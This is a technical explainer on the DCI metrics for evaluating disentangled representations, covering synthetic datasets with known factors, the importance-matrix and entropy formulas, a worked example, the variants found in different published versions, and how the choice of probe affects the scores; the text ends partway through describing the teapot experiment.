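# Measuring disentanglement, completeness and informativeness when the generating factors are known

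## Known generating factors and the datasets that supply them

A disentangled representation describes data using a separate variable for each cause of variation, such as the colour or size of an object in a picture. To measure how far a model has succeeded in learning such a representation, Eastwood and Williams (2018) proposed three scores in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*: disentanglement, completeness and informativeness (DCI). All three compare what the model has learned with the true causes of variation, so they apply only to data whose causes are known. Most such data are pictures that a computer program drew from a list of settings.

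### Factors and codes

*β-VAE* (Higgins, Matthey and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a small green apple. A colour image of the apple at 64 by 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers, hardly any of which is meaningful alone. Making the apple slightly bigger changes a great many of them at once. A learned representation, or code, c, is a much shorter list of numbers that a trained model assigns to the image. Each of its L entries, c_1 to c_L, is a code variable, and L is often 10.

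If a graphics program drew the apple, the settings it started from (shape, colour and size) are also a short description of the picture. These settings are the generating factors, z_1 to z_K. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard assumption as a two-step process in which the factors take their values first and the image is then generated from them. In the usual unsupervised setting, the model receives only the images during training. Its code is disentangled if a change in one factor, say from green to red, changes one code variable and leaves the others roughly the same. In an entangled code, c_3 might rise when the apple gets redder or bigger, so nobody could tell from c_3 alone which had happened.

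This definition is informal, and Locatello and colleagues point out that the field has not settled on a formal one.

With a disentangled code, a person can work out once what each variable stands for and then read the properties of any new picture from the code. Simple tools can read the code too. Higgins and colleagues argue that a linear classifier trained to recognise an apple's shape would still work for red apples and big ones, because the variables for colour and size would not affect it. Researchers have also hoped that models with disentangled codes would need fewer labelled examples to learn new tasks, but Locatello and colleagues trained more than 14,000 models on eight datasets and could not confirm this.

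### Four models that produce codes

Principal components analysis (PCA) is a linear method that finds the direction in pixel space along which the images vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. The code is the image's position along the first L directions. The code variables are uncorrelated but not necessarily disentangled, because the directions need not line up with the generating factors. On 200,000 computer-drawn pictures of a teapot in varying pose and colour, Eastwood and Williams found that PCA's first code variable carried information about almost every factor.

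The variational autoencoder (VAE) is a pair of neural networks. An encoder turns the image into a code and a decoder turns the code back into an image. What sets it apart from an ordinary autoencoder, as Hoffman, Riquelme and Johnson (2017), in *The Beta VAE's Implicit Prior*, explain, is that the encoder outputs a probability distribution over codes, and training keeps this distribution close to one fixed in advance. For an image x, training maximises

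E[log p(x|c)] − β · KL(q(c|x) ‖ p(c)), with β = 1.

The left-hand term is high when the decoder reproduces the image well from a code drawn from the encoder's distribution q(c|x). The KL divergence on the right measures how far q(c|x) is from the preset distribution p(c), usually a standard normal with independent components. Researchers usually use the mean of q(c|x) as the code for evaluation.

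The β-VAE of Higgins and colleagues is the same model with β set above 1. They hypothesise that a heavier penalty leaves the code less room for information, so training favours an efficient code, which should keep the factors apart when they are independent. Kim and Mnih, in *Disentangling by Factorising*, show that the penalty, averaged over the data, equals the mutual information between image and code (how much each reveals about the other) plus the distance between the overall distribution of codes and p(c). Reducing the distance pushes the code variables towards independence, but reducing the mutual information discards detail, so a β-VAE's reconstructions tend to be blurry and it can lose factors that alter only a few pixels. No single value of β suits all data. Higgins and colleagues used 4 for simple flat shapes and 250 for photographs of celebrities' faces.

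InfoGAN builds on the generative adversarial network, in which a generator makes images from random numbers, a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones, and the two networks train against each other. This set-up allows the generator to use its random inputs in a highly tangled way. In *InfoGAN*, Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016) set some of the inputs aside as a code and added a network, Q, trained to recover the code from the generated image. The generator's training objective includes a bonus, with weight λ, for codes that Q can recover. For handwritten digits, the code had one ten-way variable and two continuous ones. The model trained without labels, but once the researchers had matched each of the ten categories to a digit, the ten-way variable identified digits with an error of 5%. The continuous variables followed the slant and width of the writing. Eastwood and Williams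 obtain a code for an existing image by running it through Q and taking the mean of the output.

### Judging codes by eye

According to Eastwood and Williams, visual inspection was still the standard way to evaluate such codes when they wrote. In the usual procedure, called a latent traversal, the researcher encodes a picture, changes one code variable in steps (from −3 to 3, for example) while holding the others fixed, and decodes each step into an image. If the only change across the images is that a chair rotates, the variable seems to represent rotation. Higgins and colleagues used this method to observe that a plain VAE trained on chairs changed a chair's width and leg style together.

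A traversal is a good way to get to know one model, but using it to rank several has problems, most of which Kim and Mnih list. The result is an impression, not a quantity, and it depends on the starting picture, the random seed of the training run and when in training one looks. A sound judgement therefore needs many rows of pictures for every model. Inspecting them all takes people too long, and another group cannot reproduce the verdict. The published comparisons had further weaknesses. In the *β-VAE* figures for faces and chairs, the InfoGAN pictures are reprints from the earlier InfoGAN paper, and the sweeps cover different ranges for different models.

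The teapot experiment shows that visual inspection may reveal little about how disentangled a code is. Eastwood and Williams displayed traversals for a VAE, a β-VAE and InfoGAN, and all three appeared highly disentangled, with one kind of change per row. Yet with linear predictors, the same codes had disentanglement scores of 0.67, 0.66 and 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. Eastwood and Williams had also tuned β and λ partly by visual disentanglement, so it is not surprising that the traversals looked good.

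A traversal can also mislead because it shows how the code changes the picture, not how to recover the code from the picture. Suppose that a decoder sets the size of an object to c_1 + c_2 and its hue to c_2. Moving c_1 changes only the size, so its row looks clean, but c_1 equals size minus hue and therefore depends on both. Moving c_2 changes both size and hue, so its row looks mixed, even though c_2 is exactly the hue.

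Inspection still has some value. On flat shapes, Higgins and colleagues found that the values of β they would have picked by eye closely matched those that scored best on a numerical measure. This is evidence that inspection can help tune one type of model on very simple images, which is much easier than ranking different types.

### Datasets with known factors

Higgins and colleagues made a set of images of white shapes on a black background to compare models quantitatively. The set is now public as *dSprites*, and Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017) describe it as a "unit test", a programming term for a small check that one part of a system works. Each image is 64 by 64 pixels and shows a square, an ellipse or a heart at one of 6 scales, 40 orientations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions. The documentation lists colour as a sixth factor, but its only value is white, so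 five factors vary. The images contain no noise, and the makers chose the smallest steps between neighbouring values that still kept every image different.

3D Shapes has the same image resolution as dSprites but shows a somewhat richer scene, with an object standing in a room, in colour. The floor, wall and object each take one of 10 hues, and the object comes in 8 scales, 4 shapes and 15 orientations (Burgess and Kim, 2018, *3D Shapes Dataset*). The orientations range only from −30 to 30, whereas those in dSprites cover a full circle. *Disentanglement in Difference* (2025) calls both datasets widely adopted and tests its new model on them.

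Cars3D consists of renderings of 3D car models. In *Deep Visual Analogy-Making*, Reed, Zhang and colleagues (2015) used them to train a network to rotate objects. *Measuring Orthogonality in Representations of Generative Models* (2024) describes the dataset as 183 cars, each shown from 24 angles and 4 camera elevations. In *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World*, Gondal, Wüthrich and colleagues (2019) made MPI3D by photographing 3D-printed objects on the end of a robot arm. They added two simulated versions of the same set-up, one realistic and one deliberately crude.

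| Dataset | Factors that vary, with the number of values | Images |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites | shape 3, scale 6, orientation 40, horizontal position 32, vertical position 32 | 737,280 |
| 3D Shapes | floor hue 10, wall hue 10, object hue 10, scale 8, shape 4, orientation 15 | 480,000 |
| Cars3D | car 183, rotation 24, camera elevation 4 | 17,568 |
| MPI3D, each version | object colour 6, object shape 6, object size 2, camera height 3, background colour 3, two arm joints 40 each | 1,036,800 |

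In every row, the numbers of values multiply to the number of images, because each dataset contains every combination of factor values exactly once. This matters more than the size of the datasets because it makes the factors independent. In 3D Shapes, for example, 48,000 of the 480,000 images show an object of any given hue, and exactly 12,000 of those show each of the four shapes, so knowing the object's hue doesn't help in guessing its shape. The same is true of any other pair of factors.

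In photographs of fruit, colour and shape are correlated. Bananas are mostly yellow, so a code variable that held only colour would still help to predict shape, and an evaluator could not easily tell whether the model had mixed the two factors or the correlation came from the data. On a complete grid the factors are independent, so if a variable helps to predict both hue and shape, the code has mixed them.

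The guarantee holds for the whole grid and for random samples from it, but an evaluator can lose it by accident. Both datasets store their images in a fixed order, with one factor changing fastest, then the next, so an image's position in the file reveals its factor values. The first 40,960 images of dSprites all show a square at the smallest scale, so anyone who computes a score on the first 10,000 is using data in which two of the five factors never vary. Deliberate gaps have a milder effect. Eastwood and Williams drew each factor of their teapots independently from a uniform distribution, but then removed the reddish teapots seen from above, to test later how models cope with unseen combinations. This left colour and elevation slightly dependent in the remaining images.

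Few real collections of images look like a complete grid, and Locatello and colleagues themselves call this a toy scenario, with a few independent, evenly distributed factors and no confounding variables. Gondal and colleagues partly tested whether results on such data apply to real images by training 270 models, spread evenly over MPI3D's photographs and its two simulations. Models trained on simulated images did poorly when applied directly to the photographs, but the choice of model carried over better. The method and settings that did best on the crude simulation, retrained on the photographs, beat a randomly chosen alternative 78% of the time, against 50% for chance; for the realistic simulation the figure was 72%. So synthetic data can help in choosing a method for similar real scenes, though these photographs showed a closed, evenly lit box and were much closer to a simulation than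 most real images are.

### The ideal code

Known factors also let us define the ideal code exactly. The generating factors are already a disentangled description of the images, so Eastwood and Williams take them as the standard. If the code has as many variables as there are factors (L = K), the ideal code is c = Mz, where M is a matrix with exactly one non-zero entry in each row and each column. Each code variable is then one factor multiplied by a constant, and no factor appears twice. The order and the constants are free because training without labels gives a model no information about whether hue belongs in c_1 or c_4, or which units the dataset uses. Neither choice makes the code harder to interpret once a reader knows which variable represents which factor.

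Most codes are longer than the list of factors. In that case the ideal code has the same one-to-one structure in K of its variables, and the rest are dead, meaning that they carry no information about any factor. For an object that varies in hue, size and height above the floor, an ideal code with five variables might be

c = (dead, 2 × size, dead, −0.5 × hue, 3 × height).

A ten-variable code for dSprites should use five variables and leave the other five inactive, although a single variable cannot represent orientation over a full circle without a discontinuity.

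A code can fall short of this in several ways. If c_2 carried both size and hue, nobody could interpret it alone, and the code would be less disentangled. If three variables shared the hue and held nothing else, each would have a clear meaning, but a reader would need all three to recover the hue, so the code would be less complete. If the code lost the hue altogether, it would be less informative. Eastwood and Williams score these properties separately because a code can do well on some and badly on others.

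## How the three scores are computed

To compute the scores, an evaluator trains simple predictors, called probes, to recover the generating factors from the code. Disentanglement and completeness depend on which code variables the probes use, and informativeness depends on how accurate the probes are. With the ideal five-variable code above, a good probe for hue would use only c_4.

### From images to the importance matrix

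The evaluator first draws a sample of images, records the factor values of each one and runs the trained model on all of them. This produces two tables with one row per image, one holding the L numbers of the code and the other holding the K factor values. For a VAE, the evaluator should use the mean of the encoder's distribution as the code, because Locatello and colleagues argue that a random draw from that distribution would be a different representation.

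Next, the evaluator splits the sample into a training set and a test set for the probes. Eastwood and Williams trained on 80% of their teapot images, chose the probes' settings on 10%, and tested on the remaining 10%. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, usually work with only 1,000 samples, which they split 80/20. Locatello and colleagues draw 10,000 training points and 5,000 test points at random from the whole dataset, so the same image can appear in both sets. This hardly matters on dSprites, where only about 1% of the test images also appear in the training set. Cars3D has only 17,568 images, so about 43% of the test images also appear in the training set, and a probe could do well on those by memorising their codes.

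The evaluator then trains K probes, one per factor. Probe f_j predicts z_j from the whole code. For a continuous factor, such as the elevation of a teapot, the probe is a regressor, which predicts a number. For a factor like shape, it is a classifier, which picks a category. If a dataset numbers its shapes 1 for a square, 2 for an ellipse and 3 for a heart, a regressor will treat the ellipse as halfway between the other two. Locatello and colleagues use classifiers for every factor, even position, because each factor in their datasets takes a fixed set of values.

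The trained probes determine the importance matrix R, which has a row for each code variable and a column for each factor. The entry R_ij is a non-negative number that measures how much the probe for f_j relies on c_i, so each probe fills one column. For lasso, a form of linear regression that pushes unhelpful weights to zero, Eastwood and Williams set R_ij to the absolute value of the weight on c_i. They first rescale all code variables and factors to mean 0 and variance 1. Otherwise the importances would depend on arbitrary units, since halving a code variable doubles the weight it needs. For a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, they set R_ij to the share of the trees' splits that use c_i.

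Some descriptions transpose the matrix. Locatello and colleagues put the factors in the rows in their paper but in the columns in their code. Anyone who confuses the two layouts will in effect swap the disentanglement and completeness scores.

### Disentanglement

Row i of R lists how much each of the K probes relies on c_i. If c_i stands for one factor, nearly all of the row's total is in one place. Entropy measures how far this is from being so. For n shares p_1 to p_n that add up to 1, the entropy with logarithms to base n is

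H_n(p) = −(p_1 log_n p_1 + … + p_n log_n p_n),

where 0 × log 0 counts as 0. The entropy is 0 when one share is the whole and 1 when all n shares are equal.

The entries of a row do not usually add up to 1, so the evaluator divides each by the row's total to get the shares P_ij. The disentanglement score of the code variable is then

D_i = 1 − H_K(P_i1, …, P_iK).

A variable scores 1 if it matters for a single factor and 0 if it matters equally for all the factors. The logarithm has base K because the row has K entries. With natural logarithms, a variable that mattered equally for seven factors would score −0.95.

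The choice of base also makes the score depend on the dataset. A variable that is equally important for predicting two of the K factors, and irrelevant to the rest, has D_i = 1 − log_K 2. This is 0.37 on Cars3D (three factors), 0.57 on dSprites (five), 0.61 on 3D Shapes (six) and 0.64 on MPI3D (seven). Because the same flaw gets a different score on each dataset, a higher D on MPI3D than on Cars3D doesn't show that the model separated the factors better on MPI3D.

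To get one number for the whole code, Eastwood and Williams take a weighted average:

D = ρ_1 D_1 + … + ρ_L D_L, where ρ_i = (total of row i) / (total of all entries in R).

The weight ρ_i is the fraction of all the importance in the matrix that belongs to c_i. It makes the D_i of dead code variables negligible in the overall score. A probe may give a dead variable a tiny importance by accident, and its D_i is then arbitrary. For example, D_i is 1 if the row is (0.001, 0, 0) and 0 if the row is (0.001, 0.001, 0.001).

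In the teapot results, three variables in InfoGAN's code were dead or nearly so, and with lasso probes their individual scores were 0.43, 1.00 and 1.00. The unweighted average of each model's ten published scores is 0.77 for InfoGAN and 0.74 for the VAE. The weighted averages given earlier are 0.75 and 0.67, so discounting the unimportant variables more than doubles InfoGAN's lead.

### Completeness and informativeness

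Completeness uses the same calculation on the columns. Column j lists how much the probe for z_j relies on each of the L code variables. Dividing each entry by the column's total gives shares Q_ij, and

C_j = 1 − H_L(Q_1j, …, Q_Lj), with C = (C_1 + … + C_K) / K.

A factor has C_j = 1 if its probe uses a single code variable and C_j = 0 if its probe uses all of them equally. The logarithm's base is now L, the number of entries in a column. Each factor counts equally in the overall score because the evaluator chose the factors and presumably cares about all of them, whereas code variables need weights because some may be dead.

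Because the logarithm in C has base L, the number of code variables, adding dead variables to a code raises its completeness. A factor that two variables share equally scores 0.50 in a code of four variables and 0.70 in a code of ten. This is somewhat reasonable, since using two variables out of ten is more economical than using two out of four, but a fair comparison of C needs codes of equal length. Eastwood and Williams gave all their models ten variables.

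Informativeness does not use R at all. In the original definition, it is the average error of the probes on the test images:

I_j = average of ℓ(z_j, f_j(c)), with I = (I_1 + … + I_K) / K.

Here ℓ is an error function that suits the factor, such as squared error for a continuous one. The formula has no logarithm and again weights every factor equally. Under this definition, lower values are better, unlike for D and C. The error also depends on how complex a relationship the probe can learn, so the informativeness score I reflects both the code and the probe.

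### A worked example

Suppose that the factors are hue, scale and orientation, and that a model produces a code of four variables. After training the three probes, an evaluator has this matrix:

| | Hue | Scale | Orientation | Row total | Weight ρ_i | D_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c_1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.317 | 0.81 |
| c_2 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.300 | 0.80 |
| c_3 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.217 | 0.37 |
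| c_4 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.167 | 1.00 |
| C_j | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.50 | | | |

For c_1, dividing the row by its total of 0.95 gives shares of 0.947, 0.053 and 0. There are three factors, so the logarithms are to base 3:

H_3 = −0.947 log_3 0.947 − 0.053 log_3 0.053 = 0.047 + 0.141 = 0.188.

D_1 is therefore 0.812. The shares for c_2 are 0.056, 0.944 and 0, which give an entropy of 0.195, so D_2 is 0.805. The shares for c_3 are 0.077, 0.154 and 0.769. The three terms of its entropy are 0.180, 0.262 and 0.184, which sum to 0.625, so D_3 is 0.375. All of c_4's importance is for orientation, so its entropy is 0 and D_4 is 1.

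All the entries in the matrix add up to 3, so each weight is the row's total divided by 3. The overall score is

D = 0.317 × 0.812 + 0.300 × 0.805 + 0.217 × 0.375 + 0.167 × 1 = 0.75.

The columns already add up to 1, so their entries are the shares. There are four code variables, so the logarithms are now to base 4. Hue has an entropy of 0.068 + 0.108 + 0.108 = 0.284, which gives C = 0.72. Scale has an entropy of 0.108 + 0.100 + 0.166 = 0.374, which gives C = 0.63. Orientation is split equally between c_3 and c_4, so its entropy is log_4 2 = 0.5, which gives C = 0.50. The mean of the three unrounded scores is C = 0.61.

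In the last column of the table, c_3 has the lowest score because it holds orientation along with some scale and a little hue. If c_3 changes between two images, the object has probably rotated, but it may have grown instead. Orientation has the lowest completeness score. Its probe needs both c_3 and c_4, so someone who looked only at c_4, the one perfectly disentangled variable, would miss part of the information. The matrix does not show whether the two variables are duplicates or hold different parts of the orientation, such as its sine and cosine, so an evaluator would have to plot them against orientation to find out.

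Scale scores only 0.63, even though 85% of the importance is in c_2, because entropy rises steeply as soon as the importance is split. With three factors, a code variable with 1% of its importance on a second factor scores 0.95, and one with 5% there scores 0.82. For this reason, Dang-Nhu (2021), in *Evaluating Disentanglement of Structured Representations*, regards scores around 50% as decent on complicated 3D scenes.

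Raising K to the power 1 − D_i turns the score back into a count, the number of factors that would give the same score if they shared the variable equally. For c_3 this is 3^0.625, or 2.0. It therefore scores the same as a variable whose importance is split equally between two factors, although more than three quarters of c_3's importance is on one. The corresponding count for completeness is L to the power 1 − C_j, which gives 1.5 code variables for hue, 1.7 for scale and 2 for orientation. Unlike the scores, these counts mean the same thing whatever the number of factors or the length of the code.

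### How disentanglement and completeness come apart

Suppose there are only two factors, hue and scale, and a model stores hue twice, in c_1 and c_2, and scale once, in c_3. The probe for hue might use both copies equally:

| | Hue | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| c_1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| c_2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| c_3 | 0 | 1 |

Each code variable captures only one factor, so D is 1. The completeness of hue is 1 − log_3 2 = 0.37 and that of scale is 1, so C is 0.68. If the model also stored scale in two variables, c_3 and c_4, C would fall to 0.50 and D would still be 1.

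Now suppose that c_1 holds both factors and c_2 is dead:

| | Hue | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| c_1 | 1 | 1 |
| c_2 | 0 | 0 |

A single variable captures each factor, so C is 1. But that variable, c_1, is equally important for predicting both factors, so D is 0. Such a code can still keep all the information about both factors. In 3D Shapes, for example, the object has ten hues and eight scales. If both are numbered from 0 and c_1 is ten times the scale number plus the hue number, then 37 means scale 3 and hue 7. A decision tree with enough splits could recover both factors exactly.

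Dang-Nhu gives an interpretation that clarifies how the scores are related. If the entries of R are scaled to sum to 1, they can be treated as the probabilities of picking each pair of code variable and factor. D then measures how much knowing the variable helps in guessing the factor, and C measures how much knowing the factor helps in guessing the variable. Both D and C are 1 minus a conditional entropy. The weights ρ_i need no separate rule, because they are the probabilities of the rows.

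If every column of R has the same total, as in all of the matrices above, a short calculation from these definitions gives

C log L = D log K + (log L − H(ρ)),

where H(ρ) is the entropy of the weights and all the logarithms have the same base. The bracket is zero when every code variable is equally important. So if a code has exactly as many variables as there are factors, and uses them all equally, C and D must be the same number. They come apart when the code is longer than the list of factors, as in the example with the copied hue, or when some variables do much more of the work than others, as in the one with the dead variable. Most codes in practice have both properties.

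### Why informativeness is needed as well

A model can get a high disentanglement score (D) by learning very little. Joshi and colleagues constructed a code that kept one factor out of ten and dropped the other nine, and its D was still perfect. D measures how cleanly the code variables divide up the information in the code, and a code with only one factor has no others to mix with it. The problem would show up as high errors in the probes for the nine dropped factors.

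Noise can also remove information while leaving D and C high. If c_1 is hue plus a large random number and c_2 is scale plus another, the variables and factors still correspond one to one. The probes would use the right variables but predict the factors badly. Eastwood and Williams say that disentanglement requires a variable to respond to only one factor, while informativeness requires that response to be systematic.

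Informativeness cannot replace the other two scores either. Take hue and scale, each rescaled to variance 1, and let c_1 be their sum and c_2 their difference. Then (c_1 + c_2)/2 is the hue and (c_1 − c_2)/2 is the scale. A linear probe therefore makes no errors, but it uses both variables equally for each factor, so D and C are 0. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022), an extension of the framework, uses a linear mixture of this kind to show that a representation can allow perfect prediction and still have the worst possible disentanglement. Raw pixels are a simpler example. No two dSprites images are the same, so the pixels contain all the information about the factors, and a powerful enough probe could extract it.

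### A precursor in signal processing

Researchers working on independent component analysis (ICA) faced a similar measurement problem two decades earlier. ICA aims to recover separate signals from mixtures of them, such as individual voices from several microphones in the same room. In the standard version, the data are x = Az, where A is a mixing matrix, and the learned code is c = Wx, so c = Pz with P = WA. In a synthetic test, researchers know A and can compute P without training a probe. If the method has worked, P has the same form as the matrix M of the ideal code.

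In 1997, Yang and Amari proposed an error that measures how far P is from this ideal:

E = Σ_i (Σ_j |p_ij| / max_k |p_ik| − 1) + Σ_j (Σ_i |p_ij| / max_k |p_kj| − 1).

For each row, the left part divides every entry by the largest one, adds up the results and subtracts 1 for the largest entry itself. The right part does the same for each column. If P has rows (1, 0.2) and (0.1, 1), each part is 0.3, and adding them gives an error of 0.6. A perfect result has an error of 0.

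Eastwood and Williams point out that the row part of the Yang and Amari error has much the same purpose as D, and the column part much the same purpose as C. They reported the two parts separately, allowed codes with more variables than there are factors, and used an entropy instead of comparing entries with the maximum. They also needed the probes, because a neural network provides no matrix P that links the factors to the code. The entropy makes the scores more sensitive to small impurities. An entry 1% as large as the biggest in its row adds only 0.01 to the row's part of the error, but it lowers D_i by about 0.05 when there are three factors.

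### Differences between published versions

In *Measuring Disentanglement*, a review of the field's metrics, Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2020) warn that predictor-based scores involve many design choices and are therefore more likely to vary between implementations. The formulas for DCI vary too. The table compares five versions, including the one in disentanglement_lib, the widely used open-source library that Locatello and colleagues released with their study. All five use the weights ρ_i for D.

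| Version | Average for C | What I reports | Totals of the columns of R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastwood and Williams | plain | root-mean-square error, relative to guessing the mean | unequal with lasso, 1 with random forests |
| disentanglement_lib | weighted by column total | accuracy | 1, from boosted trees |
| Dang-Nhu | weighted by column total | error relative to the size of the factor values | unspecified; the whole matrix adds up to 1 |
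| Eastwood and colleagues | plain | 1 − error | 1 by definition |
| Rotman, Dekel and colleagues (2022) | plain | mean squared error | unequal, from lasso |

The 2018 paper has a formula for the weighted average of the D_i but none for the average of the C_j. Its published average completeness for PCA with lasso, 0.32, is the plain mean of the five scores (0.38, 0.39, 0.34, 0.24 and 0.25), and the code released with the paper also takes a plain mean. The completeness function in disentanglement_lib instead weights each factor by its column's share of R, but this almost never changes the result. The library's probes are gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each corrects the errors of those before it. The software scales their importances to add up to 1 for each factor, so all the weights are equal.

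With lasso probes, the choice between a plain and a weighted mean can affect C. *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024), for example, defines R through the size of the probe's weights, as lasso does, and weights the C_j, so its C can differ from the 2018 version. Suppose, in the worked example, that orientation is hard to predict and that lasso shrinks both of its entries from 0.50 to 0.10. The plain mean for C remains 0.61, because each C_j depends only on the shares within its column. The weighted mean rises to 0.66, because orientation, the least complete factor, now has less weight.

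Shrinking the column also affects D. The entries of c_3 are now 0.05, 0.10 and 0.10, so orientation no longer stands out, and D_3 drops from 0.37 to 0.04. The overall D drops only from 0.75 to 0.73, because c_3 now has less weight in the average. Dividing each column by its total, as Eastwood and colleagues require, would restore the original matrix and scores. Normalising has the advantage of giving every factor the same influence on D, but the drawback that a factor the code has lost counts as much as one the probe predicts perfectly. Later work has used the normalised version. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), which scores methods for finding human concepts inside neural networks, bases its implementation directly on that of Eastwood and colleagues.

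*Unsupervised Disentanglement with Tensor Product Representations on the Torus* (Rotman and colleagues) modifies D by multiplying the weighted average by rank(R)/K, where rank(R) is the number of linearly independent columns in R. The correction is meant to lower D for codes with too few useful variables to cover all the factors. If a code holds only hue, and the other two columns of R are all zeros, the rank is 1 and D falls from 1 to 0.33. But even tiny accidental importances in the empty columns will usually raise the rank back to 3 and cancel the correction, so it is useful only with probes that produce exact zeros, as lasso often does. The paper also combines D and C into a single DC-score, the square root of their product, which is high only if both are high. The worked example has a DC-score of 0.68, which doesn't show whether the problem is in the rows or the columns.

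The names of the scores also vary. Carbonneau and colleagues call disentanglement "modularity", completeness "compactness" and informativeness "explicitness". This last name can confuse readers, because Eastwood and colleagues use "explicitness" for a separate score of how easy the information is to extract. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) uses "DCI" for the weighted disentanglement score alone, so a single number with that label may not include completeness or informativeness.

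Informativeness varies the most, because it can be reported as an error, where lower is better, or as 1 minus the error, where higher is better. For example, a lasso probe predicting the teapot's azimuth (its angle of rotation) from InfoGAN's code had a relative root-mean-square error of 0.48 and a mean squared error of about 0.23. A paper could report either number as the code's informativeness, or subtract it from 1 and report 0.52 or 0.77.

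Accuracy, as used in disentanglement_lib, gives no credit for a near miss, so a prediction that is one position out of 32 away from the truth counts the same as one on the opposite side of the picture. Its lowest realistic value is also above 0. Random guessing on dSprites would get the shape right a third of the time, the scale a sixth of the time, the orientation once in 40 attempts and each position once in 32. A code that contains no information would therefore still have an informativeness of about 0.12, the average of these rates.

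## Choosing the probe and the importance measure

Disentanglement (D), completeness (C) and informativeness (I) scores all depend on the probe, so two evaluators who apply the same formulas to the same code can get different scores if they use different probes.

### Lasso

To predict factor z_j, lasso finds the weights w_1j to w_Lj that minimise

(1/2n) Σ (z_j − Σ_i w_ij c_i)² + α Σ_i |w_ij|,

where the first sum runs over n images. The left part is the squared error. The right part penalises large weights, and α sets how strongly. As before, R_ij is the absolute value of w_ij on standardised data. Lasso trains quickly, needs relatively few samples and often gives importances of exactly zero.

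The importances depend on α, though. If the code variables are standardised and uncorrelated, each weight is the correlation between c_i and z_j, moved towards zero by α (and set to zero if it would cross). Suppose there are two factors, and c_1 has a correlation of 0.8 with hue and 0.2 with scale. With α = 0, D_1 is 0.28. Without any change to the code, raising α to 0.1 changes the weights to 0.7 and 0.1 and raises D_1 to 0.46. With α = 0.2, the weight for scale is zero and D_1 is 1.

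Vafaii (2023), in *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function with Generative Modeling*, found that the lasso penalty strongly affected the DCI scores of codes with 420 variables and 11 generating factors, although the thesis gives no figures for this effect. Vafaii replaced lasso with ordinary linear regression and used permutation importance, which measures how much the prediction worsens when one code variable's values are shuffled among the images. This removes α from the procedure, but the probe is still linear.

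Lasso can also miss duplicates. If c_1 and c_2 are identical, every way of dividing a positive weight between them gives the same error and the same penalty, and the usual algorithm puts all the weight on one copy. Carbonneau and colleagues built a code of eight variables that held each of four factors twice. The correct completeness is 1 − log_8 2 = 0.67. Random forests gave 0.7, but lasso gave a perfect 1.0.

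Curved relationships cause more trouble for linear probes. Suppose a code stores the sine and cosine of an angle that is uniform over the full circle. Together they determine the angle exactly, but the cosine has no correlation with it, because the cosine falls over the first half of the circle and rises over the second. The sine has a correlation of −0.78. The best linear prediction therefore explains only 61% of the variance (6/π²), and its root-mean-square error is 0.63 times that of guessing the mean. When Carbonneau and colleagues tested such a code, informativeness was 0.6 with lasso and 1.0 with forests. Lasso also gave the code a completeness of 1.0, probably because it had dropped the cosines.

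Lasso works better when the relationship is curved but always rises. In another test, Carbonneau and colleagues gradually bent a one-to-one relationship between factors and code variables into the shape of a tangent function. Lasso's informativeness score fell as the curve became steeper, but its disentanglement and completeness scores remained accurate.

### Decision trees

Each split in a decision tree divides the images by a threshold test on one code variable, such as c_4 > 0.3. With enough splits, a tree can approximate any curve. Only the order of a variable's values affects the splits, so standardising the code is unnecessary.

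There are two common ways to get importances from trees. Eastwood and Williams count splits. Carbonneau and colleagues use Gini importance, which weights each split by the number of images it divides and by how much it reduces the impurity of the groups. For a classifier, a group's impurity is the probability that two random draws from it belong to different classes. For a regressor, it is the group's variance.

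Split count and Gini importance can rank variables in opposite orders. For example, a tree might classify 1,000 images, half of them squares and half hearts. It first splits on c_1, which produces two groups of 500, each 90% pure, and lowers the impurity from 0.50 to 0.18. In each group, it then splits on c_2, which separates 10 images, 5 of them of the minority shape. Split count makes c_2 twice as important as c_1, because the tree splits on c_2 twice and on c_1 once. Gini importance gives c_1 98% of the total. Split counts are risky for deep trees, which make many such small splits, some of which only fit noise.

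Trees represent sums poorly. If hue is (c_1 + c_2)/2, a tree has to approximate this linear function in steps, splitting first on one variable and then on the other. When Eastwood and colleagues tested codes that were linear mixtures of the factors, a linear probe had almost no error, but forests needed more capacity to reach similarly low error.

### Neural networks

A neural network can learn both curves and sums, but it has no built-in importances, because the influence of each code variable is spread over many hidden units. Eastwood and colleagues therefore add SAGE, which works with any probe. SAGE first hides all the code variables by replacing their values with random draws from the data, then reveals them one at a time. Each variable gets credit for the improvement in prediction when it is revealed. This credit depends on the order, so SAGE averages over many orders. Ten variables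 have 3,628,800 possible orders, so in practice the software samples them.

Averaging over the orders in which variables are added helps with variables that are useful only in combination. Suppose that c_1 and c_2 are each +1 or −1 at random, and that the object is red if they are equal and green otherwise. Lasso gives both a weight of zero. A tree that picks each split for its immediate benefit has no reason to split on either variable first, because neither improves the prediction alone. A network can learn the rule, and SAGE then gives each variable half of the credit, because the variable added second brings all the improvement and each is second in half of the orders.

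However, a variable that the probe uses can still have a SAGE importance of zero. Eastwood and colleagues point out that a variable may help on some images and hurt on others, and so average out to zero. They suggest a possible remedy for networks, which is to average the absolute size of each variable's effects so that positive and negative effects can't cancel. With Gini importance, a zero does mean that the forest doesn't use the variable.

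### The teapot experiment

The 2018 paper already shows how much the probe matters. In the teapot experiment, Eastwood and Williams varied five generating factors: azimuth, elevation, and the amounts of red, green and blue. From the 200,000 images, they excluded reddish teapots seen from above, which left 142,927 for training, 17,854 for validation and 17,854 for testing. They trained PCA, a VAE, a β-VAE with β = 6 and InfoGAN with λ = 6, each with ten code variables, and used the same network architecture for the last three.

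They then trained lasso probes and random forests of ten trees on each code, and chose the lasso penalty and tree depth that gave the lowest error on the validation images.

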